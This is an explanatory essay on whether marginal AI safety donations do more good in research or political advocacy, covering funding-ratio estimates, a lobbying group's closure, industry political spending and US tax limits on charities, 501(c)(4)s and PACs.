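# Political advocacy or research: where a marginal AI safety dollar does more good

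## The choice and how a marginal dollar is valued

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. The worst case is *existential*, meaning human extinction or something equally permanent. Much of the work outside the AI companies depends on gifts from foundations and individual donors, and since 2025 those donors have disagreed in public about whether new money should go to research or to politics, which here covers lobbying, public campaigns and elections. The disagreement is about the *marginal dollar*, the next dollar given on top of what a field already receives. A donor can therefore think research matters more overall and still give the next dollar to political work.

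Suppose a donor in the United States has $100,000 to give and wants only to lower the risk from AI. She could fund a technical research group such as FAR.AI or a policy research institute such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. She could pay for lobbying through the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* describes as actively looking for money. She could support a public campaign such as PauseAI US, on the same list, which organizes protests and letter-writing. She could also give the full amount to ControlAI, which briefs lawmakers and campaigns among the public. *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that ControlAI was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more.

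She could also give part of the money to a candidate. The Federal Election Commission's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) lists a cap of $3,500 per election for an individual donor. Primary and general elections count separately, so she could give at most $7,000 to one congressional campaign in a normal cycle. She would have to spend the other $93,000 outside the campaign or on other races.

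### Three kinds of work

*Technical research* is work to make AI systems behave safely, or to measure whether they do. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and control (limiting the damage a misbehaving model could do). *Policy research* is work on which laws, standards or institutions would reduce the risks from AI. *Advocacy* is work to get a policy adopted.

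"Research or politics" describes the choice poorly because policy research falls between the two. It produces papers, like technical research, but its subject is government, like advocacy. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* (2022), which maps the field at a time when, by one guess, about 60 people worked in it, sets out a spectrum that begins with strategy research. This looks for high-level goals, for instance by forecasting when transformative AI will arrive. Tactics research looks for plans to achieve those goals, and policy development turns a plan into a precise request with legal wording. Next come advocacy, which includes deciding who should make the request, to whom and when, and implementation, usually by civil servants. Later stages can also inform earlier ones. An advocate who hears the same objection in ten offices, for example, has found a likely problem with the draft.

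In *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gaps*, a September 2025 review commissioned by the research organization Rethink Priorities, Dickens prefers advocacy to technical research and, on partly different grounds, to policy research. Another donor might accept the first preference but reject the second, believing that political work is the right approach but that nobody yet knows which policies to ask for. Someone else might rank policy research below both technical research and advocacy. Treating technical and policy research as a single category hides these disagreements.

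Advocacy can be divided further by whom it tries to influence. *Lobbying* tries to influence specific legislation. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, counts an organization as lobbying if it contacts legislators or their staff to propose, support or oppose legislation, urges the public to contact them for that purpose, or advocates a bill's adoption or rejection. This definition is narrower than everyday usage because it excludes executive and administrative bodies, so pressing a federal agency to write a rule is advocacy but not lobbying. It also excludes educational material on policy questions. An institute can therefore publish a study of licensing for AI developers as research, but it is lobbying if it emails a senator's office to ask for a vote on the licensing bill. *Public campaigns* try to change what voters think or how much they care, and they count as lobbying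 only when they press for or against legislation. *Electoral spending* aims to help or defeat candidates.

Many organizations do more than one of these things. The 2022 map places Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology mostly in tactics research, policy development and advocacy, with some strategy research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute studies policy and also campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. Palisade Research combines technical work and advocacy by building demonstrations of what AI systems can do in a cyberattack in order to show them to policymakers. A donor who makes an unrestricted gift to a group like these has to guess how much of it will fund each kind of work.

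### Four legal forms

US law sorts organizations by what they may do with money, and the labels turn up constantly in this debate.

- A **501(c)(3)** is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income; under the IRS's *Exemption requirements section 501(c)(3) organizations*, lobbying may not be a substantial part of its work, and it may take no part in campaigns for or against candidates.
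- A **501(c)(4)** is a social welfare organization, which according to the IRS may lobby as its primary activity and do some campaign work as long as that is not primary, but whose donors get no charitable deduction.
- A **PAC** (political action committee) collects limited contributions, at most $5,000 a year from an individual, and may give limited sums to candidates.
- A **super PAC** may raise and spend without limit to elect or defeat candidates, but, as the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* explains, it may not give to them or coordinate its spending with them.

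A group's legal form does not always match the kind of work it does. *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research* argues for moving gifts from 501(c)(3)s to 501(c)(4)s. A commenter objected that the division between research and advocacy matters more, since several advocacy groups, including Palisade and PauseAI, are 501(c)(3)s. The author agreed but kept the tax labels as shorthand for who else can fund a group. That is a fair use of the labels, but they don't show whether a group does research or advocacy.

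### The formula

Comparing a laboratory with a lobbyist takes a common measure. The one used here has three factors:

> value per dollar = change in the probability of an outcome per dollar × value of that outcome × share of the gift that others would not have replaced

The *outcome* should be something definite: a bill passes, a candidate wins, companies adopt a safety method. Its *value* is how much better the world is if it happens. A convenient unit for AI risk is the *basis point*, 0.01 percentage points of existential risk, so an outcome that lowered the risk from 10% to 9.95% would be worth five basis points. The last factor makes the result *counterfactual*, meaning that it counts only what would not have happened without the gift. If a donor gives $100,000 to fill a group's shortfall, and a foundation would have covered $70,000 of it anyway, only 30% of the gift changed the group's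 budget.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $100,000 of lobbying raises a bill's chance of passing by a tenth of a percentage point, that the law would cut existential risk by five basis points, and that other donors would have supplied half the money. The gift then buys an expected reduction of 0.001 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.0025 basis points, or $40 million per basis point. Halving any one factor doubles that cost, which is a problem because the estimate of how much the law would cut risk usually has the least evidence behind it.

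People in the dispute do reason this way. *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (Neyman, 2025) urged gifts to a New York congressional candidate who had championed a state AI safety law. A reader then reduced the post's estimate to a cost per percentage point of winning probability and a number of basis points if the candidate won. Dividing the first by the second gives dollars per basis point. The reader left out the replacement share, which amounts to setting it at one.

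For research, the probability term is the chance that a team finds something that works multiplied by the chance that somebody then uses it. Dickens points out that neither technical nor policy research lowers risk until governments or companies adopt the results. An estimate that ignores adoption leaves out a factor that could be small.

The foundation will spend the $70,000 it no longer needs to cover on something else. Strictly, the donor should get credit for the good that does, but the replacement term in the simple formula ignores it. This omission matters little if the foundation's next-best project is weak, but a lot if that project is nearly as good as the first.

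### Marginal and average value

The probability in the formula is the change from the *next* dollar. A field's record tells a donor about its average dollar, and the two can point in opposite directions. Here is an invented case, with benefit in arbitrary units:

| | Research | Advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| Money already given | $40 million | $2 million |
| Benefit so far | 72 units | 2 units |
| Average benefit per $1 million | 1.8 units | 1.0 unit |
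| Benefit of the next $1 million | 0.2 units | 0.6 units |

Research has done 36 times as much good as advocacy in total, and nearly twice as much per dollar. But its best projects are already funded, so another million dollars would go to projects that funders passed over. The next million would do three times as much good if spent on advocacy, despite advocacy's mediocre record. The donor with $100,000 would get 0.02 units from research and 0.06 from advocacy. All of this can be true even if nobody made a mistake in the past.

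The table reflects *diminishing returns*. Funders take the most promising work first, so each further dollar tends to buy less. This is why donors look at *neglectedness*, how little money or labor a problem receives relative to its importance. Dickens offers a rule of thumb, qualified with a "maybe", that cost-effectiveness is inversely proportional to the amount invested. Under this rule, the value of the next dollar is *k/x*, where *x* is the money already in the field and *k* measures how productive the field would be at equal funding. In the table, research has nearly seven times the *k* of advocacy but twenty times the money. Dividing twenty by about seven gives advocacy's threefold advantage. If the rule holds, research is the better use of the next dollar only if its *k* is more than twenty times that of advocacy.

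The rule is a starting guess, and it could easily fail in politics. Returns may rise before they fall. A lobbying group with one employee may get no useful meetings, while the same group with six people and three years of contacts on Capitol Hill might get a clause into a bill. A campaign that loses narrowly may have achieved nothing. Small budgets are also ambiguous evidence, since funders may have overlooked the field or may have looked and thought it was hopeless. Neglectedness counts for more when funders have stayed away for some reason unrelated to merit. Advocates usually cite tax rules and worries about reputation.

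### Why the best split depends on the other half

So far we have treated each field's curve separately, but research and advocacy may be *complements*, meaning that more of one raises the value of the other. A well-drafted rule has no effect if nobody promotes it, and even a skilled lobbyist achieves little without a workable rule to promote.

The simplest model multiplies research and advocacy, so benefit = *R* × *A*, where *R* is units of research and *A* is units of advocacy. With nine units of research and one of advocacy, the benefit is 9. Another unit of research raises it to 10, while another unit of advocacy raises it to 18. With one unit of research and nine of advocacy, research adds more. In this model, whether advocacy beats research depends on the current split, and advocacy loses its advantage once enough donors fund it.

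Equal shares are best in that model only because the two inputs have equal weight. If the benefit is *R*<sup>a</sup> × *A*<sup>b</sup>, the best share for research is a/(a + b). If research counts three times as heavily (a = 3, b = 1), it should get three-quarters of the money. Even then, a field with nine units of research to one of advocacy would gain more from the next unit of advocacy. So a donor needs a view on both the right ratio and the current one. Much of the discussion about how many researchers there are per advocate covers only the current ratio.

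It is an open question how well the multiplicative model describes technical research. A safety method that is cheap and also makes a product more reliable can spread among companies without any law, so technical research can have value even when advocacy is near zero. *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research* assumes that most of the important methods instead delay a release or cost money, and that companies will treat them as optional without legislation. The model fits policy research better, since a proposed statute has no effect until a legislature passes it. Advocacy also depends on policy research. According to the 2022 map, one subtle loophole can make a regulation useless, and it is a researcher's job to find loopholes before a bill passes.

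### How the dispute became prominent

Jason Green-Lowe made the disagreement public in 2025 with *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of seven posts on the discussion site LessWrong. He had led the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that has since closed. Dickens's review followed in September and Neyman's post on the Bores campaign on October 20. On November 13 Dickens (2025) re-examined Neyman's calculation in *Epistemic Spot Check*. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who had helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large AI safety funder, choose its grants, surveyed many kinds of groups in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*. In December Neyman compared the campaign with ordinary AI safety charities, and he returned to the race the next spring in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*.

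By 2026 the titles were blunter. *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to compare ways of doing good by their results, and referred larger donors to Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises on gifts to politicians and PACs. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) made the same case to technical researchers.

Some of these writers have a stake in the answer. Green-Lowe's series opens with an appeal for his own organization, and *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* was written by someone who runs a think tank that does the kind of work the post recommends. The public argument is also lopsided because most reasoning about grants happens in private, a point raised in the comments on *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research*. The funders who keep choosing research have therefore published much less.

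## How money and staff are divided between research and advocacy

Most published estimates of the split between research and advocacy come from people who want to change it. They worked from job titles, lists of grants and, in one case, a chatbot. All of them found much more research than advocacy, but they compared different things, and their ratios range from 2:1 to about 40:1.

### Counting people

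The figure other writers reuse most comes from the third post of Green-Lowe's series, *An Activist View of AI Governance*. In 2025 he used the websites of US organizations working on AI governance, and to a lesser extent LinkedIn, to sort their staff by job title. He counted a "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" as research, and a "government relations associate" or "communications director" as advocacy. He divided managers and support staff according to the work around them. The totals were 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 to 1. Based on this method, he is confident that the true ratio is between three and four to one.

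He left out technical alignment researchers, government employees, most professors, and groups that mainly recruit people or run conferences. He also excluded the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and the ten people at his own Center for AI Policy, who he expected would soon need other jobs. These choices change the ratio of researchers to advocates only modestly. Counting all ten of his colleagues as advocates would lower it to 3.1, while counting Epoch's staff as researchers would raise it to 4.0. Including the 64 researchers he counted at three British organizations would bring it to 4.8.

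Relying on job titles is a bigger weakness, because many researchers brief officials and many advocates write reports. Green-Lowe allowed for this by guessing that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and do it half as well as professionals, which leaves about 180 researchers to 65 advocates. He also made a "snap judgment" about whether each person worked on AI governance at all, and he kept the list private, partly because some organizations would rather not be known for AI safety. The exercise took him only a few hours, so others could repeat it, but they would have to ask him for the list to check his version.

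A former colleague at the center thought that five to one was more realistic. A reader of Green-Lowe's *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), the next post in the series, objected that few people are good at both AI research and political persuasion, so people cannot simply switch from one to the other. Green-Lowe replied that he was comparing only governance research with governance advocacy and had no complaint about technical research. He agreed that companies would adopt most good technical safety ideas soon after somebody invented them.

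Given that reply, the ratio gives a donor no reason to move money from an alignment laboratory to a lobbyist. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* nevertheless applies it to a field of roughly 500 people worldwide and concludes that only about a fifth of them are doing advocacy, although Green-Lowe counted only people working on US policy. Dickens also cites the ratio, so three of the best-known arguments for advocacy rely on a count that one person made in a few hours.

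### Counting money

The dollar figures are rougher. In the executive summary it prepared for Dickens's report, Rethink Priorities says that *implementation*, the work of getting safety ideas into law and company practice, receives less than 10% as much funding as all research. It attributes the number to "quick estimates" but doesn't show them. In the body of the report, Dickens says there was no serious attempt to measure the split. A footnote gives a ChatGPT tally in which research had about twice as many people as policy and twice the budget. Dickens thought the real gap was wider because ChatGPT had counted policy research as policy, included work unrelated to existential risk and missed independent researchers.

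Green-Lowe's former colleague looked instead at the grants that funders list publicly and judged, without doing a full calculation, that less than 2% went to direct advocacy of the kind 501(c)(4) groups do. Because funders may keep political grants off their public lists, and individual donors do not appear there, the colleague gave a range of 1% to 15%. Someone who knew the field's finances guessed 2.5%. At that share, advocacy gets about $20 million a year if AI safety spending totals $800 million, which is itself a guess within a range of $400 million to $2 billion.

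| Estimate, all from 2025 | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's count | Staff in US AI governance | 3.6 researchers per advocate |
| ChatGPT tally cited by Dickens | Research and policy at large organizations | About 2 to 1, in staff and budget |
| Rethink Priorities' summary | Implementation funding against all research funding | Under 10% |
| Former Center for AI Policy employee | Direct advocacy as a share of all AI safety spending | About 2.5%, range 1% to 15% |

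A field can have 3.6 governance researchers per advocate and still spend only 2.5% of its money on advocacy, because most of the money goes to technical work that Green-Lowe did not count. The width of the last range, from 1% to 15%, matters more. Under the inverse rule of thumb from the previous section, a 2.5% share gives advocacy a 39-fold neglectedness bonus over the rest of the field. The bonus is 99-fold at 1% and less than sixfold at 15%, so its size is uncertain by a factor of about seventeen, even before accounting for how productive each kind of work is.

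The 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post that told donors to stop funding AI safety research cited particular grants instead of totals. FAR.AI had raised more than $30 million from several funders. MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, had received nearly $40 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest funder. The author looked through the 158 grants that Coefficient Giving listed for 2025 in its program on transformative AI and found three for policy work, which went to the think tank RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and a policy fellowship at Training for Good.

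The count of three was too low. A commenter named five more recipients just among the grants above $1 million: the Oxford AI governance initiative, Global Shield, the Center for a New American Security, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The author conceded that searching for the word "policy" was a poor method. The funder describes the contents of its page as "featured grants", so the list may be incomplete. Eight of 158 grants is about 5%, but there may be more than eight, and the share of dollars may differ from the share of grants.

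The claim still holds in a narrower form, since Coefficient Giving's public list shows very little for organizations whose main job is lobbying. The author had mainly been looking for grants to 501(c)(4) groups and believed that all five organizations were 501(c)(3)s. The one large exception the author found was $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a bipartisan lobbying group, in August 2024. Coefficient Giving evidently pays for a fair amount of policy research, and its grant to Global Shield was for advocacy on global catastrophic risks.

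Tax status may not explain why advocacy groups are short of money. The commenter who had stressed the distinction between research and advocacy replied that nearly all the advocacy charities were short of money too, even though foundations can fund them easily. On this view, big funders avoid open advocacy about extinction risk, whatever the group's legal status.

### Should the central activity have the most people?

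Green-Lowe uses the staff ratio to argue that the field has its priorities backwards. He thinks most people should work on the central activity, which achieves the goal directly. People who make that work more efficient help in proportion to the number of people doing it. A crew of a thousand builders can spare someone to survey the land full time, but in a crew of two, both people should be building.

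He applies this by asking how far each kind of work is from changing AI companies' incentives. Passing or enforcing a law changes them directly. Persuading the government to do so is one step away, drafting the law is two, commenting on somebody's proposal is three, and general theory is four. He would put most of the field's staff into persuasion and perhaps 10% or 20% into drafting. He places a RAND report on whether AI could cause human extinction at least four steps away, because it calls mainly for more research and names no official who should act.

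The principle doesn't hold as a general rule. Flying is an airline's central activity, but pilots are a small minority of its staff. The right proportion depends on how much each kind of work adds at the margin. In the weighted model described earlier, Green-Lowe's counts imply that another advocate is worth more than another researcher unless research is weighted more than 3.6 times as heavily as advocacy. That is a high threshold, so he may well be right about the next hire. But his conclusion depends on a judgment about the weights, and his analogy with builders and surveyors gives no basis for choosing them.

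A surveyor's work serves one site, but any number of advocates can use the same draft bill, and it may stay useful for years. Green-Lowe's examples miss this difference, so a small team of advocates is a weaker argument against policy research than he suggests. But the need for new research is also smaller, because old research stays useful. His fifth post lists "orphaned" policies, ideas that nobody has fleshed out and nobody promotes. If the list is sound, it supports his view better than the staff ratio does, because an advocate hired today would have something to promote, while another policy idea would have to wait for someone to take it up. The list also supports hiring drafters to flesh out these policies.

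Some research makes advocates more effective. A professional policy advocate who had worked in corporate lobbying argued in 2026 that companies decide when and how to engage partly by using extensive data on their audiences, and that the wrong message can do harm with some audiences. Green-Lowe accepts polling and research on opponents as direct support for advocacy, but objects to studies that no advocate, official or company is waiting for.

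His most direct evidence comes from meetings. In December 2024, at least five congressional offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. In April 2025, the director of a district office asked him for material explaining what a data center is. With about 56 advocates for 535 members of Congress, each advocate would have to cover nearly ten members and their staff. There was clearly unmet demand for basic explanations, but these anecdotes don't show how often such explanations change votes.

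### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy ran out of money in 2025, and people who followed it closely disagree about why. It never had more than ten full-time employees. In under two years it held 406 meetings with congressional offices, hosted 20 events and wrote model legislation that would have required private audits of the most advanced AI systems. Green-Lowe reported that three offices accepted its edits to their bills, but he followed Washington convention and did not name them. None of the bills passed. In its final appeal the center sought between $50,000 and $400,000 through Manifund, a website for funding projects. The upper figure is about 1% of what MATS received from one funder.

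Most of the field's institutional donors had turned the center down, which supporters saw as a clear case of underfunded advocacy. The former employee found that the major funders employed four times as many academic researchers as people with advocacy experience, and that more than ten fellowships trained AI safety researchers while none led directly into advocacy. The same writer thought funders set a very high bar because they feared that a clumsy group would make AI safety partisan or use up lawmakers' patience. The head of a think tank wrote in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that they could not see why the center went unfunded, given its strategy and its numbers.

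Others suspected that funders had good reasons for declining. A commenter on the appeal warned of *adverse selection*: when every well-informed funder has declined to fund a group, a small donor who steps in is probably choosing from the groups they rejected. Funders often know things they have no incentive to publish. One had told the center that it had heard from third parties that the center was not a valuable opportunity. The former employee later said that the center had hired too fast, put people in the wrong jobs, lacked technical expertise and lost two founding members amid disagreements over direction. After several people familiar with the funding world blamed these problems, the writer gave them more weight, but noted that nobody had called the center harmful.

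The Center for AI Policy's bankruptcy could reflect funders' doubts about the group or a shortage of money for advocacy. Encode, which lobbies on AI at state and federal level, received a fairly large grant from the Future of Life Institute and a smaller one from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had also backed the Center for AI Policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation had built the largest team on the issue. Some funders were therefore paying for advocacy but declined to rescue the Center for AI Policy, which suggests they had doubts about it. However, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the AI Policy Network, the Secure AI Project and PauseAI US were all looking for money at about the same time, which is better evidence of a shortage than one bankruptcy.

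The center's role also went unfilled. The former employee knew of no other advocacy group that was still developing a comprehensive bill against catastrophic risk. Funders let the center close because of doubts about it, but those doubts don't explain why nobody had paid for a better-run version.

### Industry lobbying

Advocates often compare their budgets with the AI industry's. The 2026 forum post compared the more than $100 million the industry spent on federal lobbying in 2025 with the $310,000 spent by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which it called the largest AI safety 501(c)(4). That ratio is more than 300 to 1, but it compares an entire industry with a single organization. The fund is also the largest only if Americans for Responsible Innovation is not counted as an AI safety group.

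Lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI issues in the first three quarters of 2025. That total involves some guesswork, because US disclosure forms list the issues a client paid for without dividing the fee among them. Eight large technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of the year, but that includes lobbying on taxes, antitrust and other issues.

If the whole safety side spends the $20 million guessed above, the industry's advantage falls to about five to one. That ratio understates the industry's advantage, because the $20 million includes staff, events and campaigns, most of which lobbying disclosures omit. Green-Lowe estimates that the real cost of influence is at least three to ten times the disclosed amount. Applying his multiplier to the industry's $100 million gives a ratio between 15 and 50 to one. All of these ratios are large, but far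 below 300 to one.

Access to policymakers in Brussels was lopsided too. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites a count of 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

### New money in 2026

Much of the argument that advocacy is badly underfunded dates from 2025, before several large gifts. The AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan advocacy group, under restrictions that kept the money out of the midterm elections. The gift equals the guess for a whole year of spending on direct advocacy. Not all of the gift goes to catastrophic risk, since the group also works on child safety and protections for workers.

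Donors also spent money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a super PAC that favors AI regulation (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026). By mid-October, *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) described a surge in such spending. Donors on the other side were already well ahead. Anthropic's $20 million was less than a sixth of what Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by AI investors and executives, had to spend, and Meta planned to put $65 million into super PACs for state races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that by late October the industry's super PACs were changing tactics as they faced a bipartisan backlash.

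Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million given by AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that hide their donors before the midterms. The total includes gifts from both Anthropic and its opponents, so it measures how much AI money entered politics, not how much went toward opposing regulation.

Far larger sums may follow. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, and that the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*, cites a TechCrunch estimate of $23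 billion in employee pledges and $53 billion in company matches, in addition to about $80 billion for the fund.

None of that $156 billion had gone to charity by late November. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) notes that the company's filing describes the founders' pledge as voluntary and revocable. The pledge's value also depends on the share price. It rose from nearly $80 billion in October to $112 billion in November, and the shares then fell 13% on their second day of trading. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their stock until spring 2027.

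The money isn't earmarked for AI safety either, and charities working on global health and animal welfare are courting the same people. Still, a tenth of one percent of the estimated employee pledges would be $23 million, more than the guess for all direct advocacy in 2025. Research charities may gain more than lobbying groups. The company will match employees' gifts by up to three to one, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), but corporate matching programs usually exclude 501(c)(4) groups. If this one does, an employee's one-dollar gift could bring a research charity four dollars but a lobbying group only one.

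### Which advocacy is still neglected

In early 2025, advocacy as a whole could fairly be called neglected. As of December 2026, some parts are much more neglected than others. Electoral work on the safety side has attracted major donors, and so has broad campaigning for AI safeguards, at least through Public First Action. Both areas have changed a great deal since anyone last counted their money and staff.

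Lobbying that names extinction or loss of control still seems to have little money and few staff. So does drafting ambitious federal legislation, unless someone has quietly taken over the center's old role. International work may have even less. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* estimates that fewer than five core AI safety organizations deal with the United Nations, even part-time. By comparison, the United Nations climate convention had admitted 3,907 nongovernmental organizations as observers by 2025. These gaps could close quickly. In a February 2026 survey, leaders in AI safety named advocacy, policy and governance as their top priorities, and funding tends to shift toward such priorities after a delay.

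In politics, the next dollar may not do much even where a budget is tiny, because there is often an opponent who is spending too. The inverse rule used earlier leaves this out, since it treats the money already in a field as the only thing that lowers returns. In a simple model, the chance of winning on an issue equals the safety side's share of all the money spent on it. If industry spends $100 million and safety groups have $20 million, another $1 million raises their chance by 0.69 percentage points. If they have only $2 million, another $1 million raises it by 0.95 points. Under the inverse rule, the next dollar would be ten times as valuable at the smaller budget, but in this model it is less than 40% more valuable.

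The model's result is very different if opponents spend only $1 million. Increasing a budget from $2 million to $3 million then raises the chance of winning by 8.3 percentage points, while increasing it from $20 million to $21 million raises it by only 0.2. A small budget is therefore a good sign that extra money will help work that hardly anyone opposes, such as teaching congressional staff how AI systems are built and tested, but it is a poor guide to the value of lobbying for a bill that the industry is already spending heavily to defeat.

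## Tax and legal limits on paying for politics

US tax law makes political gifts more expensive for many donors and bars foundations from some kinds of political spending. People often cite tax law to explain why AI safety lobbying groups have so little money, but the law allows charities and foundations to do considerably more than most of them attempt.

### What charities may do

By default, the IRS applies no fixed percentage when deciding whether lobbying is a "substantial part" of a charity's activities. It considers all the circumstances, including the charity's spending and its staff and volunteer hours. Chung (2025) explains in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a legal guide for Congress, that courts have accepted lobbying that made up between 5% and 20% of spending, but they also consider how important lobbying is to the organization and how continuously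 it lobbies. A charity that lobbies too much can lose its tax exemption and owe a tax of 5% of its lobbying spending.

Most charities can avoid this uncertainty by electing the *expenditure test* under section 501(h) of the tax code. Then only money counts, and the limits in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* depend on the charity's size:

| Charity's annual spending on its mission | Lobbying allowance |
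|---|---|
| Up to $500,000 | 20% |
| $500,000 to $1 million | $100,000 plus 15% of the amount over $500,000 |
| $1 million to $1.5 million | $175,000 plus 10% of the amount over $1 million |
| $1.5 million to $17 million | $225,000 plus 5% of the amount over $1.5 million |
| Over $17 million | $1 million |

At most a quarter of the allowance may go to *grassroots* lobbying, which urges the public to contact lawmakers. A charity that overspends pays a 25% tax on the excess. It risks losing its tax exemption only if it normally spends more than 150% of its limit over a four-year period.

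These limits are high by the standards of AI safety lobbying. A charity that spends $10 million a year may spend up to $650,000 on lobbying, including up to $162,500 on grassroots lobbying. A charity with an annual budget of $3.2 million could match the $310,000 that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent on lobbying in 2025, and a research group with a budget of $17 million could legally spend three times that amount.

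However, Chung cites a 2012 estimate that less than 2% of eligible charities had chosen this option. It would suit groups with many volunteers, such as PauseAI US, because the expenditure test, unlike the default test, does not count volunteers' hours. The cap on grassroots spending could still limit them.

The definition of lobbying is imprecise. A charity may testify at a committee's request without using any of its lobbying allowance. But a public appeal about a general policy can count as lobbying even if it names no bill, so a charity that urges people to demand a pause in AI development can't assume that its appeal counts only as education.

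The ban on charities taking part in political campaigns is absolute, but under the IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*, they may register voters, hold forums and publish voter guides if they do so without bias. Chung notes that a guide can show bias by covering only the issues the organization cares about. An AI safety charity would therefore take a legal risk if it published a guide covering only candidates' views on AI.

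The Supreme Court upheld the lobbying limit in 1983, reasoning that Congress had only declined to subsidize lobbying through tax breaks. The Court noted that a group could lobby through a 501(c)(4) and keep a separate 501(c)(3) for its other work, as the Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund do. England and Wales set no percentage limit. A charity there may campaign to change the law if that serves its charitable purpose, but it may not exist for a political purpose or support a party or candidate.

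### What foundations and donor-advised funds may pay for

A *private foundation* is a 501(c)(3) that gets its money from a few sources, often one family or company. It owes a 20% tax on anything it spends on lobbying, and another 100% if it fails to correct the mistake in time. It may still support charities that lobby. Under the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, an unrestricted grant generally doesn't trigger the tax if the foundation does not earmark it for lobbying, even if the charity later spends it on lobbying.

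The IRS's *Specific project grants* limits a foundation's grant for a particular project to the part of the project's budget that is not lobbying. If a charity plans a $500,000 project on AI licensing that includes $100,000 of lobbying, a foundation can give up to $400,000, and the charity has to raise only the other $100,000 elsewhere.

Grants to 501(c)(4)s are harder for a private foundation because it must take *expenditure responsibility*, which means monitoring and reporting how the recipient uses the money. The grant agreement must also expressly prohibit lobbying, according to Adler & Colvin's *Lobbying Overview for Private Foundations*. A foundation could therefore pay for a 501(c)(4)'s public education but not for its lobbyists. Grantmaking charities with a broad base of donors may earmark money for lobbying, but Alliance for Justice's *How Can Foundations Support Policy Change*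 (2021) explains that such a grant uses up part of both the grantmaker's and the recipient's lobbying allowances.

A *donor-advised fund* is an account at a charity from which a donor recommends grants after taking the tax deduction. The U.S. Code (2023) taxes a grant from such a fund to a non-charity unless the grant has a charitable purpose and the fund's sponsor takes expenditure responsibility. A grant for a 501(c)(4)'s educational project might meet these conditions, but donors shouldn't count on that in practice. A commenter on Kaufman's *Don't Sell Stock to Donate* (2025) warned that using a donor-advised fund rules out giving to 501(c)(4) advocacy groups and political campaigns.

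Many grantmakers stop well short of the legal limits. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *IRS Reaffirms Grants to Charities That Lobby* quotes a nonprofit group complaining that many foundation executives and advisers wrongly assume foundations may not fund charities that lobby. The IRS had written a letter to correct the misconception. In AI safety, an organizer of protests against AI development found that the funding website Manifund's standard contract restricted grantees to charitable activities, although the law allowed Manifund to support some advocacy. Manifund eventually wrote her a different contract.

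### Lobbying groups, candidates and super PACs

The main tax-law restriction on a 501(c)(4) is that election work can't be its primary activity. People usually take that to mean election work must be less than half of its spending, although the IRS also considers staff time and other resources.

Even this limit is unsettled. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a 501(c)(4) may have no *substantial* purpose outside social welfare, which could be a stricter standard. Chung thinks the difference may not matter, and notes that there is little case law on what the standard means for political activity. The IRS proposed clearer rules in 2013 but never finished them, and Congress has since barred the agency from spending money on new ones.

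Federal election law also bars incorporated 501(c)(4)s from giving to candidates. To do so, they have to set up a PAC, according to the Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity*. They can give to super PACs. Federal contractors may not make any political contributions.

Individuals can give directly to candidates if they are citizens or permanent residents. When a candidate loses the primary, donors get back whatever they gave for the general election. Neyman put Alex Bores's chance of winning his New York primary at 20% and pointed out that donors who gave the $7,000 maximum would therefore probably get back the $3,500 given for the general election. The expected cost of that $3,500 was only $700, but the campaign could count all of it when announcing how much it had raised. Bores did lose the primary, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the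 midterms* (2026).

Disclosure rules vary as much as spending rules. The Federal Election Commission lists individual donors to a campaign once their gifts total $200, and super PACs have to name their donors. A 501(c)(4) doesn't have to name its donors to the public, and since 2020 it has had to name them to the IRS only if the agency asks. If a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, voters see only the 501(c)(4)'s name.

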